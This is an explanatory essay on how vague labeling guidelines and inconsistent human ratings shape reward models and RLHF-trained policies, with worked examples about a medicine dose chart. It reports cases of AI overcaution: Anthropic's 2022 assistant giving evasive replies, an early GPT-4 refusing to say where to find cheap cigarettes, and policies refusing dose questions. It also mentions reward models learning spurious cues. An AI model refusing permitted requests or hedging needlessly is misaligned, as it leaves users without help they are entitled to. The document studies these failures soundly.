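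A better guideline may not raise agreement. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of outcomes in clinical trial reports, had an average kappa of 0.748 under the first version of its guideline and 0.738 under the second, although its creators call the updates crucial. They used the two versions on different collections of abstracts, so the small decline may be due to the texts. The updates could still have made the labels more correct, which kappa doesn't measure.

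### Which examples help

Pradhan and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects accuracy. They asked crowdworkers simple questions, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", but decided in advance which images should count, based on what an imaginary client wanted. A client looking for a "toy dog", for instance, might want children's toys or small breeds such as Chihuahuas.

The researchers first had workers search the web for images for which the question had no clear answer and name the kind of problem each one raised, such as "toy dog". This turned up problems the researchers hadn't thought of. One worker submitted a photo of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers realized he was the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. The researchers then chose some of the unclear images, labeled them, and added them to the instructions.

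Nine new workers completed each version of the task. The table shows the percentage of their labels that matched what the client wanted.

| Question and what should count | No examples | Random images | Unclear images | Concept names | Unclear images and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: only dogs | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
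| Fake dog: similar animals | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: objects and pictures | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Unclear images worked better than random ones on five of the six tasks, and concept names worked better than unclear images on all six. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that a single image may not represent its concept well. A photo of a robot dog could be an example of a robot, a toy or something made of metal, while the words "robot dog" make the relevant feature clear. For the medical rule, raters might therefore learn more from the phrase "quoting a printed dose for a named patient" than from a sample conversation about one child's medicine.

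Workers could also extend what they learned to cases the instructions didn't cover. In the version that counted wolves and foxes, the instructions said not to count robot dogs and didn't mention stuffed toys. Workers labeled stuffed toys correctly 22% of the time when they saw random examples and 100% of the time when they saw concept names. This is encouraging, but a stuffed toy resembles a robot dog much more closely than most edge cases resemble anything in a guideline.

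In the same version, the labels for wolves and foxes show that workers can agree with each other and still be wrong. With random examples, 14.8% of the labels for these dog-like animals were correct, compared with 74.1% with concept names. If all these images were equally hard, two random workers would have agreed about 75% of the time with random examples and 62% with concept names. A client who checked only agreement on these animals would therefore have chosen the worse instructions. The percentages appear to rest on 27 labels per condition, so they are rough, but the improvement in accuracy is too large to dismiss.

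People can also copy the wrong feature of an example. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions after reading sample questions. On average, 73% of a dataset's sample questions shared one pattern of words, and the same pattern appeared in about 60% of the questions the workers wrote. In Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a word refers to, 36% of the sample questions and 57% of the training questions asked for a name in much the same words.

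To check that the samples caused this, the researchers had ten graduate students write questions with and without the samples. Among questions about how long events last, 68% used "how long" when students had the samples and 38% when they didn't. For Quoref's task, the share of questions asking for a name was 32% with samples and 8% without.

Parmar and colleagues then trained models only on questions that followed each dataset's dominant pattern. They tested two sizes of the T5 language model on six datasets. The average F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) was lower on questions without the pattern, by 8.6 points for the smaller model and 4.4 points for the larger one. Both models are tiny by current standards, so today's models may be less sensitive to such patterns.

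Raters who judge responses have less opportunity to copy wording from examples than annotators who write questions, but they could still learn a surface feature. If every acceptable medical answer in a guideline ends by suggesting a doctor, raters may start to reward that sentence even when the rest of the answer is dangerous. Parmar and colleagues recommend using varied examples and showing each annotator a different random selection from a growing pool. Doing this at a labeling company would reduce shared habits, but raters might also agree less because they would have learned from different cases.

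### Decided cases and discussion

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested past decisions as an alternative to written rules. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 crowdworkers from two demographic groups to rate how toxic posts were. Some participants worked from written rules. The others saw 15 similar items with earlier decisions for each new item and marked which ones were precedents. The system then determined the new decision from those precedents.

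Decisions based on precedents were more accurate in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. In the fifth, the Reddit community Am I the Asshole, the gain was 3.3 points and not significant. The p-values for the other four gains ranged from 0.010 to 0.045, so a strict correction for five comparisons would leave at most one of them significant.

After marking precedents, participants also gave their own decision, which didn't have to follow them. In the four groups that had improved, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions by people working from rules. Reading similar cases may not help much if raters can ignore them, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. In Am I the Asshole, by contrast, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators' tolerance of ambiguous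 posts may explain the difference.

"Accurate" here meant matching the group's existing decisions, and the precedents came from the same collection. That target makes sense for a community that wants to keep applying its own norms, but a company with a terse medical rule may not have earlier decisions worth following. If its precedents were labels that raters had guessed, making them binding would lead later raters to repeat those guesses more consistently.

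Someone therefore has to decide the first cases well, and many teams do this by discussing them. In *A Full-fledged Commit Message Quality Checker Based on Machine Learning*, Faragó, Färber and Petrov (2023) studied the notes that programmers write when they change code. The hardest rule in their guideline was that a note should explain what changed and why, not how. Five software developers, each with at least eight years of experience, rated 404 notes on a four-point scale and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.42 to 0.72.

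The discussions produced decisions that weren't in the rule's wording. For instance, a note about several unrelated changes could pass if it gave a reason for each. The team added examples and comments to the guideline, then split more notes among pairs of developers, who could no longer see one another's ratings or discuss disagreements. Kappa averaged 0.63 across these pairs, so most of the improvement remained after the discussions ended.

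There was no control group, so practice may explain part of the gain. The same people did both stages, so they could remember conversations that a newcomer would have to work out from the guide. No outside authority checked their answers, as the senior lawyer did for Webber's students.

Finally, the team removed notes the developers disagreed on, along with any they had marked as uncertain, which were 18% of those they rated. Its model therefore trained on a cleaner dataset with fewer edge cases. If a company did the same with the dose chart, the reward model would get no label for it and would have to extrapolate from other cases.

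### The case against giving reasons

Explaining the reason for a rule can make raters less consistent. Many raters who are told only not to give medical advice might agree on refusing the parent. If they are also told that the aim is to prevent harm, each has to estimate whether a misread chart is more dangerous than a parent's guess, and reasonable people will estimate differently. The volunteers in experiments by Struchiner and colleagues knew the purpose of every rule and still disagreed when someone broke a rule's wording but not its purpose.

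Raters may also apply a reason more broadly than the guideline writer wants. In the dog experiment, the imaginary client who counted wolves and foxes as dogs was training a model to avoid animals, but workers weren't told this. Knowing it would have given them a good reason to include wolves, but an equally good reason to include animals that look nothing like dogs, which the client wanted to leave out. Without the reason, nearly everyone labeled those animals correctly.

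The company may have more than one reason for a rule. Its doctors may worry about doses while its lawyers worry about liability, and a sentence that satisfies both groups could be too vague to help raters. If the company gives only the doctors' reason, raters will make exceptions that the lawyers would not accept.

These arguments give good grounds to doubt that adding a reason will raise agreement, but weaker grounds for leaving it out, because raters who don't know the purpose may agree on a literal reading that the guideline's writers never intended. If 90% of raters would decline to quote the chart without a reason and 60% would with one, agreement between two raters falls from 82% to 52%. But if the writers wanted the model to quote it, the share of correct labels rises from 10% to 40%. The majority is still wrong, but the company can at least see from the disagreement that something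 needs attention.

A guideline can limit this disagreement by specifying what to do when the wording and the reason conflict. For example, raters might be required to follow the wording wherever it is clear and use the reason only where it isn't. That would probably keep most of the agreement on ordinary cases while helping with edge cases, but raters would first have to agree on whether the wording was clear.

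### When to settle a case

Writing more into a guideline also costs money, and legal scholars have studied a similar trade-off. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, before people act. A court settles the content of a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", afterwards, when it judges what somebody did.

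A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, but it takes less work to use, because nobody has to work out the answer again each time. Rules can also cover too much or too little. The speed limit applies to a driver who may be safe going faster on an empty road in good weather, and it permits 95 km/h in fog.

In the dose-chart case, "Do not give medical advice" works more like a standard than a rule, because nobody settles what it means until a rater has to choose a label. A court that applies a standard can publish its decision and reasons for others to follow, but a rater's label comes without an explanation.

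Settling a case in advance therefore makes most sense when it will come up often. Suppose experts need ten hours to agree on a sub-rule about dose charts, and raters without it spend five extra minutes per label. The sub-rule saves time after 120 labels. If expert time costs four times as much per hour as rater time, it saves money after 480. It may be worth writing even for fewer labels, because the extra five minutes don't guarantee a correct label.

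For rarer cases, it may take less work to let raters flag an item and have someone who knows the rule's purpose decide the case and add it to the file. Raters need some idea of the purpose to know when to flag. Suppose the sub-rule forbids stating a dose for a particular person, and a user pastes in a doctor's handwritten note and asks the model to transcribe it. A rater who knows only the sub-rule will mark down a response that copies out the dose, and will have no reason to flag it.

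## How a reward model combines inconsistent labels

If nobody flags an edge case, the reward model trains on its label. The training data usually contains many similar pairs of responses, about different children and different medicines, rather than 100 raters' judgments of the same pair. The model learns to give similar texts similar scores. The arithmetic is easier to follow if we treat these pairs as one pair judged by 100 raters.

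The scores fit the labels best when the model's predicted probability that the refusal wins equals $p$, the share of raters who chose it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards is then the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{quote}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The formula treats a split the same way whatever caused it, but the cause decides whether the gap is any use to the developer.

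### Careless errors

Suppose the guideline clearly calls for the refusal, and 90% of careful raters would choose it. But the raters are in a hurry, and they flip 20% of the labels by misclicking or mixing up the two responses. The refusal keeps 80% of its 90% and gains 20% of the other 10%, so 74% of the observed labels favor it. The reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05.

The refusal still scores higher. If a fraction $e$ of labels flips at random, the observed share is $(1-2e)p + e$, which stays above one half whenever $p$ is above one half and $e$ is below it. Careless errors therefore don't reverse a preference, but they make it look weaker, so the developer needs more labels to detect it.

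### A guess that most raters share

Now suppose all the raters are careful but the rule is ambiguous. Sixty of the 100 raters read "Do not give medical advice" as a ban on stating doses and choose the refusal, and the other 40 choose the quotation. The fitted gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41, which looks like a mild preference.

It can become a strong one when the developer trains the policy. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual objective of this step, which is to maximize the reward minus a coefficient, $\beta$, times the policy's divergence from the model it started as. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the policy's odds of refusing are its starting odds multiplied by an exponential of the reward gap:

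$$\frac{\pi(\text{refuse})}{\pi(\text{quote})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}{\pi_0(\text{quote})} \times e^{(r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{quote}})/\beta} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}{\pi_0(\text{quote})} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a coefficient of 1 and equal starting odds, the policy refuses 60% of the time, as often as the raters did. A coefficient of 0.1 raises the raters' 1.5-to-1 odds to the tenth power, so the policy favors refusal by about 58 to 1. The table shows the results for other splits, also with equal starting odds.

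| Raters who choose the refusal | Reward gap | Policy refuses, coefficient 1 | Policy refuses, coefficient 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 74% | 1.05 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The bottom two rows show the careless and the careful raters. With the lower coefficient, the careless raters' errors make no practical difference to the policy. The 60% row is more troubling because a parent who asks about a dose would almost always get a refusal, with no way of knowing that four in ten raters wanted the model to answer.

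In real training, the starting odds are rarely equal. If the original model quoted the chart 99 times out of 100, the policy would refuse only 37% of the time with the same reward gap. Training also usually stops before it reaches the best trade-off. Random labeling errors would also weaken the policy's preference for refusal. If 20% of the labels in the 60–40 case flipped at random, the observed share would be 56% and the policy would favor refusal by 11 to 1 instead of 58 to 1.

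### When there are more than two responses

Raters compare two responses at a time, but a policy can produce many, and the reward model has to score all of them on one scale. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how it does this when its input omits something that affects the labels, which they call hidden context. Hidden context can be the rater's identity, the date, or the objective the rater had in mind. They mention raters who "simply interpret the labeling instructions differently" as one source.

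They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average. With $n$ responses, the count for response $a$ is its average win rate:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own version differs only by a rescaling that leaves the order alone.

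Suppose a third response quotes the chart and also refers the parent to a pharmacist. The 60 raters who read the rule as a ban on doses rank refusing first, quoting with a referral second and quoting alone last. The other 40 rank quoting with a referral first, quoting alone second and refusing last.

| Response | Beats refusal | Beats quote and refer | Beats quote only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
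| Refuse | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Quote and refer | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Quote only | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Quoting with a referral gets the highest reward, although most raters put refusal first. No three scores can reproduce all of these win rates under the Bradley-Terry formula. The best fit scores quoting with a referral 0.31 points above refusal, so the reward model predicts that raters prefer it to refusal 58% of the time, but they chose it in only 40% of those comparisons. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy would favor quoting with a referral over refusal by about 21 to 1.

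Borda counts can pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head, as happens to refusal here. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of how machine learning systems combine preferences, lists this among their known failures. The failure looks rather attractive in this case because nobody ranks the winning compromise last, but the compromise wins only because raters also compared it with the bare quotation, which it always beats. Without that response, refusal would have won by 60 to 40. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up and that labels are unlimited. In practice, the outcome depends partly on which responses the model happened to generate for raters. The survey credits Dai and Fleisig with the related point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model's possible outputs are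 vast and change during training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 raters who want refusals falsely ranked quoting alone above quoting with a referral, the averages would be 0.6 for refusing, 0.5 for quoting alone and 0.4 for quoting with a referral, so refusal would win. Raters who work alone are unlikely to try this, but an organized group could.

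Comparisons also omit how much better one response is than the other. Suppose the 60 raters think refusing benefits the parent 1 point more than quoting, and the other 40 think quoting benefits the parent 10 points more than refusing. On average, quoting is ahead by 3.4 points, yet refusal wins 60% of the comparisons, just as it would if both groups saw differences of the same size. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences could also be dangerous, because it would favor whoever has the most extreme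 ones.

### Whether disagreement averages out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that one kind of disagreement between raters averages out with enough data. If each response has an average value, and hidden context adds random noise that is independent for each response and follows the same well-behaved distribution for all of them, the reward model ranks responses by their average value.

Different readings of a rule shift labels in a consistent direction that depends on the content of the response, unlike that kind of noise. The reading that bans doses lowers the value of every response that states a dose and raises the value of every refusal.

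Adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the response that the guideline was meant to favor. A majority vote of 11 raters is then right 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if the guideline's wording leads each rater to the wrong response 60% of the time, the same votes are right only 25% and 2% of the time, and collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

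Labels from raters who talk to each other may also not be independent. If 100 raters work in ten teams, and each team follows its supervisor's ruling on dose charts, the developer has 100 labels but only ten independent readings. If those readings split 60–40, the standard error of the share who refuse is about 15 percentage points instead of 5. The developer would learn more from one more supervisor's ruling than from another thousand labels from the same ten teams.

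Averaging labels cancels out raters' slips but not misreadings they share. A dataset usually contains both, and a 60–40 split looks the same whichever caused it.

### What a reward model can learn instead of the rule

A reward model is fitted to whatever features of the text go with winning. If raters split evenly over whether to quote the chart, that choice has no effect on the fitted reward. But if raters on both sides tend to prefer tidy formatting, and the tidier response wins 60% of the time, tidy formatting gets the 0.41-point advantage. Training then pushes the policy strongly toward tidy formatting and gives it no signal about doses.

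While building *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observed that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues, such as the format of the text. They give no figures and say they left the finding out of the main paper because they had not studied it enough, so it is an experienced team's observation rather than an experimental result.

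Researchers measured the effect of adding more inconsistent data by gathering public preference pairs over eight rounds and training reward models on them without filtering. The average score across several benchmarks rose only from 70.0 to 72.2. When they filtered the same data using human labels and AI graders that had human-labeled examples to follow, the score rose from 71.0 to 79.0, and when they also reversed labels that looked wrong, it reached 83.0. Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs did not help. But over 99% of their full dataset contains prompts or responses written by language models, and language models also labeled much of the public data of this kind. The result therefore shows that volume can't make up for poor labels in general, but it is weaker evidence about labels from human raters in particular.

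*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined how well a reward model fits its own training labels. It compared versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project before and after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The model scored the raters' preferred response higher in 57% of the 160,800 pairs before this training and in 74% afterwards. The paper calls the remaining 26% alignment resistance. This includes the 8% of pairs on which the model agreed with the raters before training but disagreed afterwards.

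The researchers attribute part of the resistance to ambiguous pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, which they used to label each response, found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness within 73% of the pairs, and the researchers read pairs themselves and confirmed that the two responses were often indistinguishable. Where GPT-4 Turbo did find a difference, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly throughout, but on only 34% of those the reward model ranked wrongly throughout.

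A reward model can resist labels because it has learned the majority's preference, so resistance isn't necessarily a fault. In the example of careless raters, 26% of the labels favored the wrong response, so a reward model that always ranked the refusal first would have had a resistance of exactly 26%. Revel and colleagues' figure is the same only by coincidence. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts are consistent with the reward model having learned the majority's preference, but also with two language models sharing a bias. Revel and colleagues warn that some of the labels may change with the model that assigns them.

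The other test points more clearly to a fault. A language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, and agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made the preferred response sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other response rose by 13%. The effect is small, but a guideline about medical advice gives no reason for cheerfulness to matter at all.

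A model can also learn the habits of particular people. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers, using BERT, a language model tiny by today's standards. Adding the writer's ID to each example raised accuracy on all three datasets by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, though one gain was not statistically significant. BERT could also identify some of the most prolific writers from the text alone, especially in the two smaller datasets.

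On one of these, OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points when the researchers tested BERT on writers it had not trained on. To check whether these writers' questions were simply harder, they took the most prolific writers and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, because BERT had been relying on how people wrote. Doing the same in the largest dataset, which had about 400,000 examples from 380 people, made little difference.

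Unlike these annotators, a rater who only picks a response writes no text whose style a model could learn. But some raters also write the prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they chatted with the model. A reward model trained on their labels could in principle have learned to associate each person's writing style with that person's idea of "helpful". Nobody seems to have tested this, but a developer could do so with Geva and colleagues' remedy. The developer would hold back all the labels from a few raters and check whether the reward model predicts them as well as it predicts new labels from the others.

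A reward model can miss the distinction that matters even when its labels are consistent. Shen and colleagues gave reward models pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Models based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA preferred the answer that belonged to the prompt 53.6% of the time, close to chance, while people did so 82.8% of the time. Today's much stronger models probably do better. But the dose chart requires the same skill, because "What does the chart say for 14 kg?" and "How much should I give him?" use similar words and may need different answers. If a reward model can't tell them apart, the labels for one will affect how the policy answers the other. Shen and colleagues also found that a policy trained with a more consistent reward model gave more useful answers, so a reward model's weaknesses carry over to the policy.

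### Predicting a spread of scores

If a single number hides the disagreement, a reward model could output more than one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a whole distribution of scores for each response. In the simpler version, the model outputs an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

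where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ means that hidden context changes the score a lot. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

The researchers mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness labels from HH-RLHF without marking which were which, so their test resembles a guideline with two unstated purposes. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. They also measured how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

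| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both, mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both, mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both, mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
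| Categorical, cautious | Both, mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The models detected the mixture: the text could explain a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together. The preference for harmful responses fell in the cautious versions, which rate each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores and so mark down any response that scores terribly under either objective. Predicting a spread of scores did not reduce that preference by itself.

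For the dose chart, a cautious reward model would probably score quoting with a referral highest, because every rater puts it first or second, while 40% of them put refusal last. It would have less basis for ranking refusal against the bare quotation, since raters disagree about both. A cautious model would also penalize responses that the guideline writers wanted if a few raters wrongly believed that the rule forbids any mention of medicine. A wide spread of scores is more useful for flagging cases for review, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine such responses by hand.

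### Supplying the missing context

A developer could also record what each rater had in mind and give that to the reward model. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, justify this by splitting the reward model's error into two parts. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two responses and $\hat{\Delta}$ the model's estimate of it. Let $c$ be the true context and $\hat{c}$ the context that the model assumes. Then

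$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \leq |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model had the correct context, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong one. For the dose chart, the context is the purpose of the rule. If raters recorded the purpose they assumed for each label, the 60–40 split might turn into two groups that each agree 95% of the time, with reward gaps of 2.94 in opposite directions. The developer would then have to choose a purpose before training the policy, a decision the terse guideline had left to the raters.

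The method works only if reward models use the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which one context favors the first response and another favors the second. Without the context, models could only guess. With a one-sentence criterion, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90.1% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 86.7% of the time, and 98.5% after training on similar examples. When the context was a scenario from which the model had to infer what mattered, the same reward model was correct 74.9% of the time before training and 96.2% after.

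These examples were deliberately easy. The reward model had more trouble when the researchers stated that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get high ratings. Before training, its ratings still matched users' ordinary preferences 64.8% of the time, when they should have matched well under half the time. Training lowered that to 51.8%, which suggests that the model still didn't fully follow the instruction. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

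A rater working from a terse guideline may not be able to say which purpose they assumed. Another experiment by Pitis and colleagues suggests that a company might infer it from a few dozen of the rater's labels. They invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo label responses as each user would, and then had it guess the profile from some of the labels. The reward model correctly predicted 53% of the remaining labels with no profile, 76% with a profile guessed from 32 labels, and 80% with the true profile. Human raters, though, are surely less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo imitating a user.

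Liu and colleagues supplied context earlier, when raters labeled the pairs. They compared reward models trained on two sets of labels. Raters for the first set saw only the conversation and the two responses, while raters for the second also saw notes on each item, written by a language model, that included criteria for judging it. The first set improved the average benchmark score by 0.4 points and the second by 1.1. However, the two sets covered different pairs, and reward models trained on those pairs before the relabeling had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.7-point advantage is weak evidence that the notes helped. A third set, from raters who also had search engines and AI assistants, improved the score by 3.2 points.

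### Trusting some raters more than others

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, instead estimate how reliable each rater is. Their method assumes that each pair of responses has one true preference, which may be a tie. It starts with a guess at the true preferences, estimates how often each rater gives each label for each possible true preference, and uses those estimates to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize. It then drops the pairs it classifies as ties and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

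They tested this with methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With the most common of these, direct preference optimization, and labels from MultiPref, a Llama 3 model's win rate against an older GPT-4 on a benchmark of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Scores also improved in most of the other comparisons, though a Qwen model's win rate on the same benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The benchmarks measure general quality, so they don't show whether a model follows a particular rule in edge cases.

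The method handles careless raters well, but it can make the labels worse when raters share a misreading, because it scores them by how well they match an answer inferred from their own labels. Suppose everyone is right on 90% of ordinary items, 5% of items are like the dose chart, and the intended answer is to quote the chart. If the method takes the majority's refusal as the truth, the 60 raters who refuse get a reliability of about 0.91 and the 40 who quote get about 0.86. A vote weighted by reliability then favors refusal by 61 to 39 instead of 60 to 40. This small shift is in the wrong direction, and it would be larger if more of the items were ambiguous.

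The weighting doesn't preserve the disagreement either. With the scaling coefficient set to 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a 60–40 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. Every contested pair that stays in the data still has a single winner, so the lower weight makes training push less hard toward refusal but doesn't show the model that 40% of raters wanted the opposite.

Dropping ties may matter more. Simply combining the votes classed 12% of MultiPref pairs as ties, while Huang and colleagues' method classed 29% as ties. Many of the extra ties are pairs on which raters disagreed. Dropping them removes noise from the training data, but if the dose chart is among them, the policy's behavior in that case will depend on what it learned from others.

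The assumption that there is one true preference is disputable. For *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, without having to choose the best. Asked when the country became independent, for instance, a person can defend either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority approval. A method that keeps only the winner would discard the other acceptable responses.

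That percentage can't show that people held distinct and coherent views, although some of their written explanations suggest that they did. The participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

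Their question could still be useful to a company with a terse guideline. If raters judged each response to the dose-chart prompt separately, the company would learn whether the 60 who prefer the refusal think quoting the chart breaks the rule, or think both responses are acceptable and the refusal is slightly better. An ordinary preference pair has the same label in either case.

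## Rater guesses that showed up in models, and the use of AI graders instead

Developers occasionally trace a model's bad behavior to the instructions its raters were given. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such explanations. In one case a repaired model supported the diagnosis, but otherwise the companies offered little more than a plausible remark.

### Evasive answers at Anthropic

The crowdworkers who rated responses for Anthropic's 2022 assistant interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and once a user had said something objectionable, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) says this happened because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness.

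By their account, the instructions asked only for the more harmless response. "I can't answer that" harms nobody, so workers who chose it were applying the wording correctly. The workers didn't know that the developers also wanted the model to explain its objections, both to let people see its reasoning and to keep it useful.

Bai and colleagues observed the evasive replies but inferred their link to the instructions. They write that the instructions "likely" produced a lot of data favoring evasiveness, but they don't report how many labels favored it. Another possible cause, given in a footnote, is that workers had to pick the more *harmful* response at each step. Such labels teach a reward model what to avoid, and a canned refusal avoids all of it. Raters who admired thoughtful answers could therefore still have produced an evasive model, because nobody asked them which answer was best.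 The researchers also suspect that the assistant grew more evasive in the later stages of reinforcement learning, so the amount of training may have mattered too.

A change of instructions provides slightly firmer evidence. When Anthropic compared finished models for the new paper, it told workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over one trained only for helpfulness than in the earlier paper. The new instruction could explain the difference, but Anthropic had also switched from Upwork and Mechanical Turk to Surge AI for its workers.

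For its new model, Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI grader. The grader saw two responses and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The model trained on these labels was almost never evasive. With too much training, though, it became harsh toward users who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". As with the crowdworkers, the instructions had effects that the researchers hadn't foreseen. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve.

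### GPT-4 and the cheap cigarettes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) notes that after RLHF, models sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocuous requests or hedged too much. It explains that such behaviors "can arise when instructions to labelers were underspecified".

For example, when a user asked an early version of GPT-4 where to find cheap cigarettes, it refused, saying it could not help anyone obtain "illegal or harmful products". A later version discouraged smoking and then suggested discount stores and duty-free shops. Raters could have caused the refusal. If their guidelines opposed helping people get harmful products but didn't specify whether legal products counted, declining would have looked safer to them.

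OpenAI doesn't connect this example to any particular label or instruction. It says only that such failures "can arise" this way, and its report doesn't compare models trained on labels from vague instructions with models trained on labels from precise ones. The early model might have refused because it had seen too few safe requests that sounded dangerous, or because the reward model had overgeneralized from correct refusals.

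The repair doesn't show what the cause was either, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It added safety prompts and more training examples, and had GPT-4 classify responses using written rubrics. A rubric might sort responses into refusals in the desired style, rambling refusals, responses with forbidden content, and safe answers. The finished model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests 29% more often. Any of these changes could have contributed, as could GPT-4's greater capability.

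### The hotline and the model that refused everything

OpenAI gave more detail a year later in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, raters ranked responses to requests about self-harm, and some favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. The researchers cite this as an example of raters falling back on personal biases when instructions are underspecified.

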